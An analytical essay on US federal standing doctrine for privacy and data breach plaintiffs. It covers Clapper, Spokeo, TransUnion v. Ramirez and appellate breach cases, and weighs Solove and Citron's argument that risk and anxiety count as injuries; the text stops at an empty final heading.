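# Solove and Citron on Privacy Harm and Standing to Sue

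## To 2017: what federal courts required of people whose data was mishandled

A privacy harm is an injury that a person suffers because someone else mishandled information about them by leaking it, getting it wrong, or using it in ways the person never agreed to. People with such injuries often cannot get a hearing in US federal court, because judges first require an injury of a kind they recognize and have often doubted that the mishandling of data is one. Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, has spent much of his career studying what privacy is. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, is best known for her work on online abuse. Since 2018, the two have argued that the courts recognize too few kinds of injury, beginning with the risk and anxiety that follow data breaches. They were responding to a body of law that the federal courts had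 mostly built by 2017, parts of which were inconsistent with each other.

### Standing, and why harm can come up twice

Article III of the Constitution limits the federal courts to deciding "Cases" and "Controversies." The Supreme Court has derived from those words the doctrine of standing, which determines who may sue. Justice Samuel Alito restated its elements in *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016): the plaintiff must have suffered an injury in fact, the injury must be "fairly traceable" to what the defendant did, and a ruling for the plaintiff must be likely to remedy it.

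When data plaintiffs fail to establish standing, it is usually on the first element, injury in fact. The injury must be concrete (it really exists), particular to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. An injury shared with many others can still qualify, since each victim of a mass accident is hurt individually. In a class action, the named plaintiffs must show that they themselves were injured.

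Standing settles only whether the court may hear the case. The plaintiff also needs a legal claim, and many claims require proof of harm. Negligence, a common claim after a data breach, requires damage as well as carelessness. A plaintiff may therefore have to show harm under both the Constitution and negligence law. A judge could accept that a raised risk of fraud is an injury in fact and still hold that it is not a cognizable harm, meaning one for which negligence law offers a remedy. Defendants therefore challenge both standing and the claim itself. In *Reilly v. Ceridian Corp*, a 2011 data breach case, the trial court dismissed the suit for lack of standing and, in the alternative, for failure to state a claim.

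### What Congress can add

Congress can remove the second of these hurdles by including a private right of action and statutory damages in a statute. A private right of action lets individuals sue over violations instead of leaving enforcement to government agencies. Statutory damages are a fixed sum that the plaintiff collects without proving the size of a loss.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 has both. It governs companies that compile reports on people for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. They must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". They must also notify those who supply and use the information of their duties, limit the reports they provide to employers, and post a toll-free number for people to request their own reports. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liability for willful noncompliance*, a company that willfully breaks any of these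 rules owes each affected consumer either the actual loss or between $100 and $1,000. The court may add punitive damages, and a winning plaintiff recovers attorney's fees. Congress introduced the fixed sums in 1996. A company that was merely negligent still pays only for losses the consumer can prove.

Fixed sums allow compensation for losses that may be real but impossible to value. For example, an employer who passes over an applicant because of a false report seldom explains why. In a class action, however, fixed sums can add up to a large award even if the violation hurt no one. At the $100 minimum, a hundred thousand consumers would be owed $10 million. Congress faced this problem after a 2003 amendment barred merchants from printing card expiration dates on receipts. Many merchants shortened the card number but left the date on, and plaintiffs filed hundreds of suits. According to findings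 that Congress later adopted, none of the suits alleged harm to anyone's identity. In 2008 Congress declared retroactively that those merchants had not acted willfully.

For a willful violation, then, an FCRA plaintiff can win without proving any loss. Whether the same plaintiff can get into federal court without one is a separate question, and the statute cannot answer it alone. (The FCRA also permits suits in other competent courts. That matters because Article III does not bind state judges.)

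### Clapper: how likely must a future harm be?

The case that most shaped the law on future injuries was about government surveillance, not companies. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. On the day the law was enacted, a group of lawyers and of human rights, labor and media organizations sued to strike it down. They said their work required sensitive calls and emails with the kind of people the government would want to monitor.

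They offered two theories of injury. One was that there was an "objectively reasonable likelihood" that the government would intercept their communications at some point. The other was that the risk of interception was already harming them, because they avoided certain calls and emails, spoke in generalities, and expected to travel abroad for conversations they could otherwise have had by phone. A federal appeals court accepted both theories, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected them by five votes to four in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013).

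On the first theory, Alito wrote for the majority that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that a reasonable likelihood is not enough. He then divided the feared interception into five steps. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts, use Section 702 when it had other methods available, get its procedures approved by the special court that oversees such surveillance, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and catch the particular communications in which the plaintiffs took part. Every step required a guess, and several of the guesses were about what independent officials would decide.

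The plaintiffs had no evidence that the government had ever monitored them under Section 702. At oral argument someone suggested that the government could tell a judge in private whether it was doing so. Alito called the idea "puzzling" because the plaintiffs had the burden of proving standing. He added that a terrorist could otherwise find out whether he was under surveillance by filing a suit and watching the outcome. That concern may be fair in surveillance cases, but as a general rule, putting the burden on plaintiffs is hard on anyone whose injury is hidden from them, because the party with the evidence has no duty to produce it at this stage.

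The majority also rejected the plaintiffs' spending as a basis for standing, holding that plaintiffs "cannot manufacture standing" by spending money in response to a harm that is not certainly impending. Otherwise, Alito wrote, anyone with a reasonable fear could secure a lower standard "for the price of a plane ticket", a phrase he borrowed from a judge on the court below. He added that the new law had not clearly caused the expense, because the plaintiffs had much the same reason to be careful before 2008, when the government was already conducting surveillance under older powers.

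In footnote 5, Alito conceded that the Court's cases do not always require literal certainty, and that the Court has sometimes found standing based on a "substantial risk" of harm, which may lead people reasonably to spend money on avoiding it. He did not say whether this test differed from "certainly impending", only that the plaintiffs failed it too. Lower courts were left with two standards and no instruction about which to use, and the choice could decide the case of someone whose Social Security number had been stolen.

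Plaintiffs could also argue that *Clapper* should be read narrowly. The majority opinion stresses that the standing inquiry is "especially rigorous" when a plaintiff asks judges to declare another branch of government's action unconstitutional, and that the Court has often turned away challenges to intelligence programs. A customer suing a shop over a stolen card number raises neither concern. But the phrase "certainly impending" is not itself limited to such cases, and defendants' lawyers quoted it in others.

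### Spokeo: what kind of harm counts?

*Clapper* was about timing. *Spokeo* concerned a harm that had, if it was a harm at all, already happened.

Spokeo ran a "people search engine", a website that compiled profiles of individuals from many databases and marketed them to employers and others. Someone searched for Thomas Robins, and the resulting profile, he alleged, falsely described him as a married father in his fifties with a job, a graduate degree and a comfortable income, and showed somebody else's photograph. Robins was out of work and looking for a job, and he argued that the profile made him look overqualified, too expensive and unlikely to move. He sued under the FCRA on behalf of a class, alleging willful violations.

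The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the case proceed in 2014. It reasoned that Robins was complaining about a violation of his own statutory rights, and that his interest in how others handled his credit information was individual, not collective. In 2016 the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back by a vote of six to two. Alito wrote that the Ninth Circuit's two reasons concerned whether the injury was particular to Robins and did not show that it was concrete. Concreteness is a separate requirement, and it means the injury must be "real" and not "abstract".

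A real injury can be intangible. The Court had long treated restrictions on speech or worship as concrete harms, even though they cause no bodily or financial loss. Alito gave judges two guides for deciding whether an intangible harm is concrete. The first is history, meaning whether the harm has a "close relationship" to one that English or American courts have traditionally accepted as a basis for a lawsuit. The second is the judgment of Congress, which is "well positioned" to identify intangible harms and can give legal protection to real injuries that the law previously ignored.

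But Congress's judgment is not final. A plaintiff cannot rely on a "bare procedural violation" with no concrete harm, such as a company's failure to send a required notice about information that was entirely accurate. Even inaccurate information may be harmless. Alito wrote that it is difficult to imagine how publishing an incorrect zip code, without more, could hurt anyone, an example that later courts kept returning to. Still, a "risk of real harm" can sometimes be concrete enough. The old law of libel let people recover even when their harm was hard to prove or measure, and the violation of a procedural right can likewise be enough to sue.

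The majority did not say how close a "close relationship" must be or how much risk is enough, and it took no position on whether Robins himself had standing. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined in dissent by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with much of the reasoning but saw no need to send the case back, because errors about a job-seeker's education, family and wealth were "[f]ar from an incorrect zip code".

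Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but added a different theory. Historically, he wrote, courts presumed an injury whenever someone violated a right that belonged to the plaintiff personally. A landowner, for example, could sue a trespasser merely for setting foot on the land. Only plaintiffs enforcing duties owed to the public at large had to show special damage to themselves. On that view, the duty to provide a toll-free number is owed to everyone, and Robins could not sue over it without showing such damage. Spokeo might have owed the duty of accuracy to Robins himself, and if so, violating it would be enough for him to sue. This theory is much more favorable to data plaintiffs than the majority's approach, because plaintiffs whose own rights were violated would not have to show further harm.

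The same three Ninth Circuit judges took up the case again and in August 2017 found standing a second time. In *Robins v. Spokeo, Inc*, Judge O'Scannlain (2017) asked whether Congress wrote these provisions to protect a concrete interest of the consumer, and whether the alleged violations actually harmed that interest or created a material risk of harming it.

O'Scannlain answered the first question using both of the Supreme Court's guides, Congress's judgment and history. Employers and lenders rely heavily on consumer reports, and a consumer may never learn who has read one, so Congress had good reason to protect accuracy without requiring further proof of injury. The closest historical parallel was libel. Spokeo objected that libel had required a statement damaging to the victim's reputation, whereas the FCRA covers any inaccuracy, including a flattering one. O'Scannlain replied that the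 test requires a close relationship, not an exact match. A stricter judge could have read the Supreme Court's opinion correctly and still decided this point the other way.

The second question concerned the errors themselves. Employers care about age, marital status, education and employment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, had argued in support of Robins that even flattering mistakes can make an applicant look dishonest or overqualified. O'Scannlain allowed that a trivial error, such as an age wrong by a day, might be different. He also found that *Clapper* did not apply, because it dealt with injuries that had yet to happen, while Spokeo had already published its report. It did not matter how likely Robins was to lose a particular job. In a footnote, he declined to say what would follow if a company had prepared a false report but never published it. The Supreme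 Court took up that question in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* in 2021.

### Two answers for victims of data breaches

Most people affected by a data breach have only a letter saying that a stranger may have their details, not a false profile. Their problem is almost exactly the one in *Clapper*, because the future harm depends on what an unknown third party decides to do, and they spend money in the meantime to guard against it. Both before and after *Clapper*, the appeals courts disagreed about whether such people had standing to sue.

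The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, gave the stricter answer in *Reilly*. In December 2009 a hacker got into the systems of Ceridian, a payroll company. The breach exposed information on 27,000 employees at 1,900 companies, including Social Security numbers and in some cases birth dates or bank account details (Balasubramani, *Third Circuit Says Data Breach Plaintiffs Lack Standing Absent Misuse of Data*, 2012). Investigators could not tell whether the hacker had read or copied anything. Two employees of a law firm that used Ceridian sued over the increased risk of identity theft, the cost of monitoring their credit, and their distress. The court upheld the dismissal of their suit. It said the test is "actuality, not hypothetical speculations", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *Risk of ID Theft Does Not Confer Standing for Data Breach Suit*, and found nothing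 to suggest that anyone had misused the data or ever would.

Citron and Solove's 2018 article, *Risk and Anxiety*, cites *Reilly* as an example of a court relying on *Clapper*, but the Third Circuit decided *Reilly* on December 12, 2011, more than fourteen months before *Clapper*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2012), a legal advocacy group, was already describing *Reilly* as a departure from Seventh and Ninth Circuit rulings in similar cases. The error does not undermine Citron and Solove's larger complaint, but it slightly changes the explanation. Some judges were dismissing breach victims' suits without relying on *Clapper*, so a narrower reading of *Clapper* would not by itself have given those victims standing.

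*Reilly* had harsh results in the trial courts bound by it. In a later suit against the company Paytime, one plaintiff alleged that his security clearance was suspended because of the breach, which sent him to a different job site and added four hours a day to his commute. According to EPIC, a privacy organization, the judge dismissed his claim with the rest, reading *Reilly* to require dismissal of breach cases without allegations such as actual misuse of the hacked data. The Third Circuit has since softened its position, reversing a dismissal in 2022 that had relied on *Reilly*, according to Inside Class Actions' *Data Breach and the Dark Web* (2022).

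The Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, reached the opposite conclusion in *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus Group* (2015), a case against the department store. In 2013, hackers had used malware that exposed about 350,000 customers' payment cards. Hilary Remijas alleged that she had used a store credit card there in August and December of that year. Another named plaintiff, Frank, alleged that she had found fraudulent charges on her debit account and that scammers had then targeted her through her cell phone. The trial judge dismissed the suit for lack of standing, and the appeals court reversed. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the Seventh Circuit was the first federal appeals court after *Clapper* to accept the risk of future harm from a data breach as a basis for standing.

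The judges relied on footnote 5 to reach this conclusion. Faegre Drinker's *Seventh Circuit Concludes Plaintiffs Have Standing to Sue* (2015) explains that the court inferred a "substantial risk" to the other customers because thieves had already misused 9,200 of the cards. The judges asked why else hackers would break into a store's database, and said customers should not have to wait for fraud before they could sue. Because the risk was substantial, the money customers spent protecting themselves was a reasonable response to it rather than the self-inflicted expense that *Clapper* had dismissed.

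The two cases came out differently partly because of their facts. Nobody knew whether Ceridian's hacker had taken anything, while Neiman Marcus's hackers were plainly thieves. But the facts do not explain all of the difference. The 9,200 misused cards were under 3 percent of those exposed, so most of the class had suffered no known fraud and would have lacked standing under *Reilly*'s requirement of "actuality." The Seventh Circuit allowed them to sue because of what it inferred from the hackers' purpose. Even so, it based standing on fairly solid grounds, namely the trouble and expense of undoing fraudulent charges and guarding against new ones, and it was "dubious" about the plaintiffs' other theories of injury. The holding did not depend on distress, which the *Reilly* plaintiffs had alleged without success.

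## 2018: risk and anxiety as injuries from data breaches

Data breach lawsuits usually include evidence that the company was careless. Solove and Citron (2018), in *Risk and Anxiety*, observed that most courts nonetheless dismissed these suits early for lack of harm. They attributed this to judges wanting harm to be "visceral" and "vested." A visceral harm is easy to see and measure, like a broken leg or an emptied bank account. A vested harm has already happened or is about to. A stolen Social Security number that nobody has used yet meets neither requirement. Nineteenth-century tort law similarly required physical injury or loss of property.

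Solove and Citron discuss standing and the underlying legal claim together because they think judges treat harm in nearly the same way for both. This is true of many opinions, but most of the precedents Solove and Citron rely on come from tort law, and a precedent that helps a plaintiff prove negligence may be less useful for establishing standing in federal court.

### Three claims that usually fail

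Breach victims typically claim that they face a higher risk of fraud, have spent time or money guarding against it, and are anxious about it.

Courts usually call the risk speculative. In *Key v. DSW* (2006), thieves had accessed the financial data of 96,000 shoe-store customers, and the judge saw only a possibility of harm "at some unidentified point in the indefinite future." Other judges objected that nobody knew how skilled the hackers were or what they wanted. One thought fraud unlikely because a year had passed without any. That inference is reasonable for card numbers, which banks cancel quickly, but poor for Social Security numbers. Solove and Citron quote a consumer advocate who said that a smart thief would hoard Social Security numbers and use them a couple of years later.

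The other two claims usually fail along with the first. If the risk is speculative, judges treat the cost of credit monitoring as money the plaintiffs chose to spend, and they worry, as the majority did in *Clapper*, that people will manufacture an injury. Anxiety is the least successful claim, and courts have rejected it nearly every time.

### The stolen backup tapes

All three problems came up in a case about a car break-in. In September 2011 a thief in San Antonio smashed the window of an SAIC employee's car and took a GPS unit, a stereo and several backup tapes. SAIC was a government contractor, and the tapes held personal and medical records of 4.7 million members of the US military and their families. Thirty-three people sued, of whom 24 alleged no misuse of their data. They claimed that the theft had made them 9.5 times as likely as the average person to suffer identity theft.

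Judge James Boasberg (2014), in *In re Science Applications International Corp*, called the degree to which the risk of identity theft had increased "irrelevant." The question was whether identity theft was "certainly impending," and he thought it plainly was not. The tapes might have been in a Texas landfill. For a plaintiff to be harmed, the thief would have to realize what the tapes were, find a tape reader and the right software, decrypt the encrypted portion, work out the database format, and then misuse or sell that plaintiff's details.

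Boasberg did consider the size of the risk, although Solove and Citron quote his word "irrelevant" to show that courts dismiss risk even when plaintiffs quantify it. Under *Clapper*'s alternative test of "substantial risk," he used another figure from the plaintiffs' complaint, which said that about 19 percent of breach victims experience identity theft. He expected these plaintiffs' risk to be lower because the theft was unsophisticated. He thought a large relative increase was not enough if the resulting risk was still modest. One can doubt that a chance of nearly one in five is modest, but that is a disagreement about how much risk is enough for standing.

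Boasberg was more rigid about precautions. He agreed that it was sensible for the plaintiffs to monitor their credit, as SAIC had told them to do, but held that under *Clapper* the expense did not count as an injury. Their anxiety did not count either, "even if their fears are rational."

### Is a risk an injury already?

The law professor Ryan Calo, whom Solove and Citron quote, had argued that merely being at risk of a privacy harm is not a harm in itself, just as "a chance of a burn" is not a burn. (Calo does accept anxiety after a breach as a harm.)

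Solove and Citron argue that a breach leaves people worse off immediately. They imagine two identical safes for sale, except that strangers may know the combination to one and the owner cannot change it. Nobody would pay the same for both, even if no one ever opens the compromised safe. Likewise, a person who catches a symptomless virus that makes a painful disease more likely is already worse off. Breach victims may also put off buying a house or changing jobs because a thief could ruin their credit report at the wrong moment.

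The safe illustrates vulnerability well but is less useful as a guide to compensation, because a safe has a resale price and people do not normally sell their Social Security numbers. The SAIC plaintiffs argued that their medical records had lost value, citing black-market prices of $14 to $25 each. Boasberg replied that none of them had planned to sell. Solove and Citron avoid this problem by asking what it would cost to insure against the risk.

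If a breach raises someone's chance of losing $1,000 from 1 percent to 10 percent, their expected loss (the probability multiplied by the amount) rises from $10 to $100. The breach has therefore cost that person $90 on average, although there is a 90 percent chance they will lose nothing.

This calculation puts a value on the risk but does not show whether the loss is imminent. A rise of 0.09 percentage points in the chance of losing $100,000 is also worth $90. A 9-point rise in the chance of losing $1,000 at some point in the next twenty years has the same value, before any discounting for delay. One can put a price on any risk, however small or remote, so a judge cannot use the existence of a price to decide which risks are serious and imminent enough for standing.

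Solove and Citron could reply that the harm need not be imminent, because the injury is the increased risk, which has already occurred. But if every increase in risk is an injury, anyone who fears a future harm can describe it as a present one, and the imminence requirement no longer excludes anything. Boasberg cited an earlier federal appeals decision that rejected this argument for a similar reason, holding that harm must be "actual" or "imminent" and not merely "increased." Solove and Citron's theory therefore needs its own threshold for how much added risk counts as an injury, and setting it depends mostly on their method for assessing risk.

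Solove and Citron have a strong practical argument against making people wait to sue until their data is misused. By the time a thief uses the data, the deadline for suing may have passed and the evidence may be gone. Some victims of identity theft face bankruptcy, but in the 2012 figures they cite, the median loss was $300 and the average cost of repairing the theft was $1,769.

### How close are the legal analogies?

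The main analogy for risk is medical malpractice. In *Petriello v. Kalman* (1990), a physician's error damaged a woman's intestines and left her with an 8 to 16 percent chance of a future bowel obstruction. Connecticut's highest court allowed her compensation for that risk in proportion to its likelihood. Her chance of future harm was lower than the 19 percent in the SAIC complaint. Unlike most breach victims, though, she had already suffered a clear injury, so the risk affected only how much she should recover.

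Solove and Citron anticipate the objection that a reckless driver also puts others at risk and owes nothing to those he misses. They respond that the driver's risk ends once he has gone by, while the risk from a breach or a botched operation continues. This difference explains why a breach is worse than a near miss, but a breach still causes no physical injury.

They also cite environmental law, which often treats risk as a substitute for proven injury. Much of that law is regulation by agencies under statutes, which shows that governments may act on risk but not that each exposed person can sue. *Duke Power* (1978) is more useful because it was about standing in federal court, and the Supreme Court accepted possible health and genetic effects of radiation exposure as an injury in fact.

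The precedents on anxiety are older and more numerous. Assault, which protects people from the fear of being struck, goes back more than six centuries. The privacy torts, which most states recognize, let people sue over intrusions into their private affairs or the publication of private facts, and they can recover damages for distress alone. The wrestler Hulk Hogan won $115 million in compensatory damages from the website Gawker for posting a sex video of him. Solove and Citron ask why he could recover so much for embarrassment when people whose Social Security numbers are stolen recover nothing for their anxiety.

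There are fairly good reasons to distinguish data breaches from the Gawker case. Gawker chose to publish the video, and the public saw it, whereas a company that suffers a breach has usually been careless, and someone else took the data. The privacy torts also require conduct that is "highly offensive" to a reasonable person. And in many breaches it is unclear whether anyone has looked at the data, which is why Boasberg rejected most of the SAIC plaintiffs' privacy claims.

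Breach of confidentiality is a closer analogy. A patient can recover when a doctor reveals medical information, even if it is not embarrassing, because the harm is the betrayal of trust. A hospital that leaves its records unprotected has let its patients down in a similar way, although it did not intend to reveal anything. The analogy is much weaker for a shop or restaurant, where customers hand over a card without confiding in anyone.

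Some courts have also compensated people for fear of disease, including a police officer bitten by a patient with AIDS. These cases may be the best match for data breaches, since the fear concerns something that might happen later because of someone else's negligence. But as Solove and Citron acknowledge, most courts require proof that the plaintiff was exposed to HIV. The equivalent in a breach would be proof that a thief had the data, so these cases would help hacking victims but not people whose data is merely missing.

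These analogies show that judges can assess risk and distress when they want to, so the common complaint that such harms are impossible to assess is weak. The analogies are less decisive for standing, because under *Spokeo* courts look to harms "traditionally" accepted as a basis for lawsuits, and courts began compensating people for a lost chance of recovery only recently.

### A method for deciding which breaches count

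Solove and Citron do not want courts to find harm in every breach, as Solove stressed when he announced the article in TeachPrivacy's *Risk and Anxiety Theory of Data Breach Harms* (2018). They ask judges to start with the likelihood and magnitude of the possible injury, on a sliding scale, so that a small chance of a very serious harm can be enough. Judges should then consider how sensitive the data is and how exposed it was, including what a thief could do by combining it with other data. A mother's maiden name is harmless by itself, but a thief could use it to answer a password-recovery question. Judges should also consider anything that reduces the danger, such as the fact that many card companies do not hold customers responsible for fraudulent charges.

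Finally, judges should ask which precautions a reasonable person would take after weighing their cost against their benefit, and use that cost as a measure of the harm, regardless of what the plaintiff actually spent. For anxiety, they should ask whether a reasonable person would feel it about the risk that the precautions cannot remove. Credit monitoring leaves much of the risk in place, since it reports fraud only after it happens and will not show that someone has emptied a bank account.

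Solove and Citron apply the method to eight scenarios. In one, a thief steals a portable device containing personal data, and nobody knows whether the thief wanted the data or the device. They say this case "could go either way." A court should ask what the device is worth without the data, whether the thief might have known what was on it, and how easily someone could use the data for fraud. Encryption counts strongly against harm if the keys are safe.

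In another scenario, the device is missing. The owner may have left it in a taxi, so there is generally too little evidence of a risk of fraud. People might still have a claim for anxiety if the data is embarrassing or highly sensitive, because they can reasonably dread a stranger reading it.

The SAIC tapes fit the first of these scenarios. They contained Social Security numbers and only part of the data was encrypted, which favors the plaintiffs. But the thief also took the stereo, which suggests an ordinary car burglar, and reading the tapes required special equipment. Boasberg considered largely the same facts, and a judge using Solove and Citron's method could easily have agreed with him about the risk of fraud. The method would have made more difference to the anxiety claim, because the tapes contained medical records.

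### Objections to the theory

One objection is that plaintiffs could create standing by running up expenses. Solove and Citron answer that plaintiffs would gain nothing by this under an objective test, because the award would depend on what a reasonable person would spend, not on what the plaintiff spent. That answers the objection, but it also means that a person who spent nothing and did not worry about the breach could apparently recover the cost of precautions they never took. A court deciding standing might not accept a reasonable person's hypothetical expenses as proof that this plaintiff was injured.

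Causation is harder to prove because the same Social Security number may have leaked several times. The breach at the health insurer Anthem may have exposed as many as 80 million people, and the one at Equifax, a credit bureau, may have affected 143 million. Fraud victims can rarely tell which leak the thief used. In the SAIC case, six plaintiffs alleged fraud, but five complained only about existing card or bank accounts, and the tapes contained no financial data. Boasberg noted that about 3.3 percent of Americans had suffered identity theft in 2010. At that rate, roughly 155,000 of the 4.7 million people on the tapes would be victims in a given year even without a breach. Only the sixth plaintiff, who got letters about loans he had never applied for, could link the fraud to the stolen data.

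Solove and Citron use this difficulty as a reason to recognize harm at the time of the breach, when it is clear which company lost the data. That helps, but a court would then have to decide how much risk this breach added beyond the earlier ones, which may be very little if thieves already had the number. Their method considers how new data combines with old, which tends to make each additional breach look worse, but it does not directly address repeated leaks of the same data.

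In a 2019 review for Jotwell, the law professor Tal Zarsky found the article's account of harm convincing but had doubts about giving courts a larger role. Lawsuits are expensive, may discourage innovation and can mainly enrich lawyers. Judges usually lack expertise in security, and a ruling years after a breach may do little to make companies take precautions. Zarsky conceded that denying harm is an awkward way to keep cases out of court but considered it acceptable.

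Solove and Citron had acknowledged most of these problems, as well as the possibility of ruinous class actions, but they argue that the alternatives also fall short. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, had brought only about sixty data security cases since 2002. If the problem is with remedies, they say, courts should limit the remedies openly. They compare a judge who denies harm for this reason to an apple picker who says that the apples on the high branches are not apples. Their call for candor is persuasive, but it does not answer Zarsky's doubt about whether lawsuits improve security.

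### The appeals courts, 2018 to spring 2021

Appeals courts kept disagreeing. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, eventually took the strict side, first in a case where no data had leaked. A Godiva chocolate shop gave David Muransky a receipt showing ten digits of his card number, when federal law allowed only the last five. He sued on behalf of a class, and Godiva agreed to pay $6.3 million. In 2019 a panel of the court upheld the settlement. It reasoned that Congress had adopted the rule to reduce the risk of identity theft, so even a marginal increase in that risk was a concrete injury.

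The full court vacated the panel's opinion and on October 28, 2020 ruled the other way, seven to three. (Citron and Solove's "Privacy Harms," published in 2022, still cites the panel's ruling.) In *Muransky v. Godiva Chocolatier, Inc*, Judge Britt Grant (2020) held that a risk must be "material" and that Muransky had alleged no facts about how large his risk was. She also rejected his comparison with breach of confidence, because no third party had seen the receipt and paying a cashier does not create a confidential relationship. She added that commentators still described the tort as "emerging" in the United States in the 1980s, which weakens the argument that it is a traditional basis for lawsuits.

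Judge Charles Wilson's dissent came close to Solove and Citron's position. He argued that Congress had meant to protect people from the heightened risk itself, so the harm occurred as soon as the shop printed the receipt. Grant replied in a footnote that courts would then have to look for "a material risk of a risk." Her reply has some merit but does not fully answer Wilson's argument, because if the risk is the harm, a court need only ask whether the risk exists and is large enough to matter.

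About three months later, the same court decided a case about an actual theft. According to BCLP's *Eleventh Circuit Finds No Article III Standing in Data Breach Class Action*, a hacker had spent roughly a year stealing card details from customers of PDQ, a restaurant chain. I Tan Tsao canceled his cards and sued, citing the risk of fraud and his loss of time, reward points and access to his accounts. In *Tsao v. Captiva MVP Restaurant*, Judge Gerald Tjoflat (2021) wrote the opinion affirming the dismissal of his suit. The court relied partly on a government report, which found, according to JD Supra, that thieves generally cannot open new accounts with card details alone. Tsao also had not alleged that anyone had misused the customers' data.

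The court also held Tsao's own caution against him. *Data Breach Plaintiff Doesn’t Have Standing in the Absence of Fraud*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's view that Tsao had canceled his cards, "effectively eliminating the risk of credit card fraud in the future." Yet the court dismissed the cost of canceling them as self-inflicted. Solove criticized the ruling on TeachPrivacy, noting that PDQ's notice had reportedly urged customers to "remain vigilant." Under his and Citron's method, the continuing risk would also be low, because new cards had removed most of it, but the reasonable cost of replacing them would count as harm. That seems the better result, since Tsao would have had no reason to cancel his cards if PDQ had kept the data safe.

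On April 26, 2021, in *McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Associates*, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, took a middle position on whether the risk of future harm from a data breach is enough for standing to sue. An employee had accidentally emailed about 65 colleagues a spreadsheet with the Social Security numbers and other details of about 130 current and former staff. Akin Gump's *Second Circuit Weighs In on Article III Standing in Data Breach Lawsuits* lists four circuits that had not accepted such risk as enough and three that had suggested it could be. The Second Circuit tried to reconcile their rulings. According to Midpage (2021), it decided that increased risk can establish standing, depending on whether someone targeted the data, whether anyone has misused any of it, and how sensitive it is.

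The McMorris plaintiffs lost because only the sensitivity of the data favored them. Solove and Citron's method might not have helped them much, since Solove and Citron also doubt that accidental exposure usually creates enough risk of fraud. They disagree with the Second Circuit more about precautions. The court would count the cost of precautions as an injury only if the plaintiff had first shown a substantial risk of identity theft, whereas Solove and Citron would count the cost of an inexpensive precaution against even a small chance of serious harm.

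## 2021 to 2022: the critique of TransUnion and the case against requiring harm

Two months after *McMorris*, the U.S. Supreme Court returned to the FCRA in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The case was about false records, not stolen ones, but it also affected breach victims because the Court decided when a risk of harm can support a claim for damages.

### The terrorist alerts

TransUnion is one of the three largest US credit bureaus. In 2002 it began selling businesses an extra check that showed whether a customer's name was on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It is generally illegal to do business with people on the list. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged many law-abiding people who shared a name with someone on the list.

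TransUnion knew about the problem. In 2005 Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, sued because the company had matched her with a Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. A jury awarded her $800,000 and wrote on the verdict form that TransUnion should "completely revam[p]" its practices. The trial judge cut the award to $150,000. TransUnion began requiring an exact match and calling people "potential" matches, but it still did not compare birth dates.

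In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The salesman refused to sell him one because Ramirez was on a "terrorist list," and his wife had to buy the car in her own name. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, it sent him a copy that left out the alert, then a separate letter about the match that left out the required summary of his rights. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters over about seven months.

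The jury found willful violations. It set statutory damages at $984.22 per class member and added punitive damages of $6,353.08 each, which came to more than $60 million in all. The Ninth Circuit held that the punitive damages were so large that they violated due process. It reduced them to $3,936.88 per person, exactly four times the statutory damages, which brought the total to about $40 million (opinion attached to TransUnion's petition to the Supreme Court, TransUnion 2020).

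The Supreme Court then split the class by a vote of five to four. The parties had agreed that TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 members to potential creditors during the seven months. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that these members had suffered a harm close to defamation, even if "potential match" was literally true. The other 6,332 had no standing. Kavanaugh compared their files to a defamatory letter that the writer keeps in a desk drawer. On the two claims about the mailings, only Ramirez had standing, because there was no evidence that any other class member had opened them.

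The 6,332 class members lost partly for lack of proof. Their claims covered 46 months, but the agreed count of reports sent to lenders covered only seven. They argued that people usually request their credit file when they are about to apply for credit, so lenders had probably seen many more of the alerts. Kavanaugh called this "a serious argument" but said their lawyers should have gathered evidence from the class members. If lenders had obtained reports at the same rate throughout the 46 months, and independently in each seven-month period, they would have seen about four in five of the class's files. That estimate is probably too high, since some people apply for credit repeatedly and others hardly ever. Even a correct estimate would not have identified which members were affected, and Kavanaugh required every person who collected damages to have standing.

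### Risk and distress after the ruling

The class also argued that the alerts put everyone at risk, relying on the Court's statement in *Spokeo* that a "risk of real harm" can be concrete. Kavanaugh replied that a person facing an imminent and substantial risk can ask for an injunction to prevent the harm. TransUnion argued that risk alone is not enough for damages, because a victim can sue once the harm happens and there is nothing to compensate if it never does. Kavanaugh found this argument "persuasive" and gave the example of a woman who gets home safely after driving ahead of a reckless driver.

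Solove and Citron answered that example in 2018 by saying that the driver's danger soon passes. Their answer works fairly well here, because the alert stayed in the file for the next lender to see. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, asked why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. The majority had no good answer to Justice Clarence Thomas's point, in the main dissent, that Robins had sought damages in *Spokeo* and the Court had still told the Ninth Circuit to consider the degree of risk.

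Kavanaugh left an exception for cases where exposure to the risk "itself causes a separate concrete harm." He acknowledged in a footnote that knowing about a risk may cause emotional harm in the present, but said the Court took no position on whether that would be enough for standing. The 6,332 class members had not claimed distress or proved that they knew about the alerts.

The decision was therefore worse for Solove and Citron's theory of risk than for their theory of anxiety, although anxiety had been the less successful claim in the lower courts. But the exception only helps people who find out about a false record. Those who never do have no reason to worry or spend money on precautions, and may not know why a lender turned them down.

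### Is the injury requirement a modern invention?

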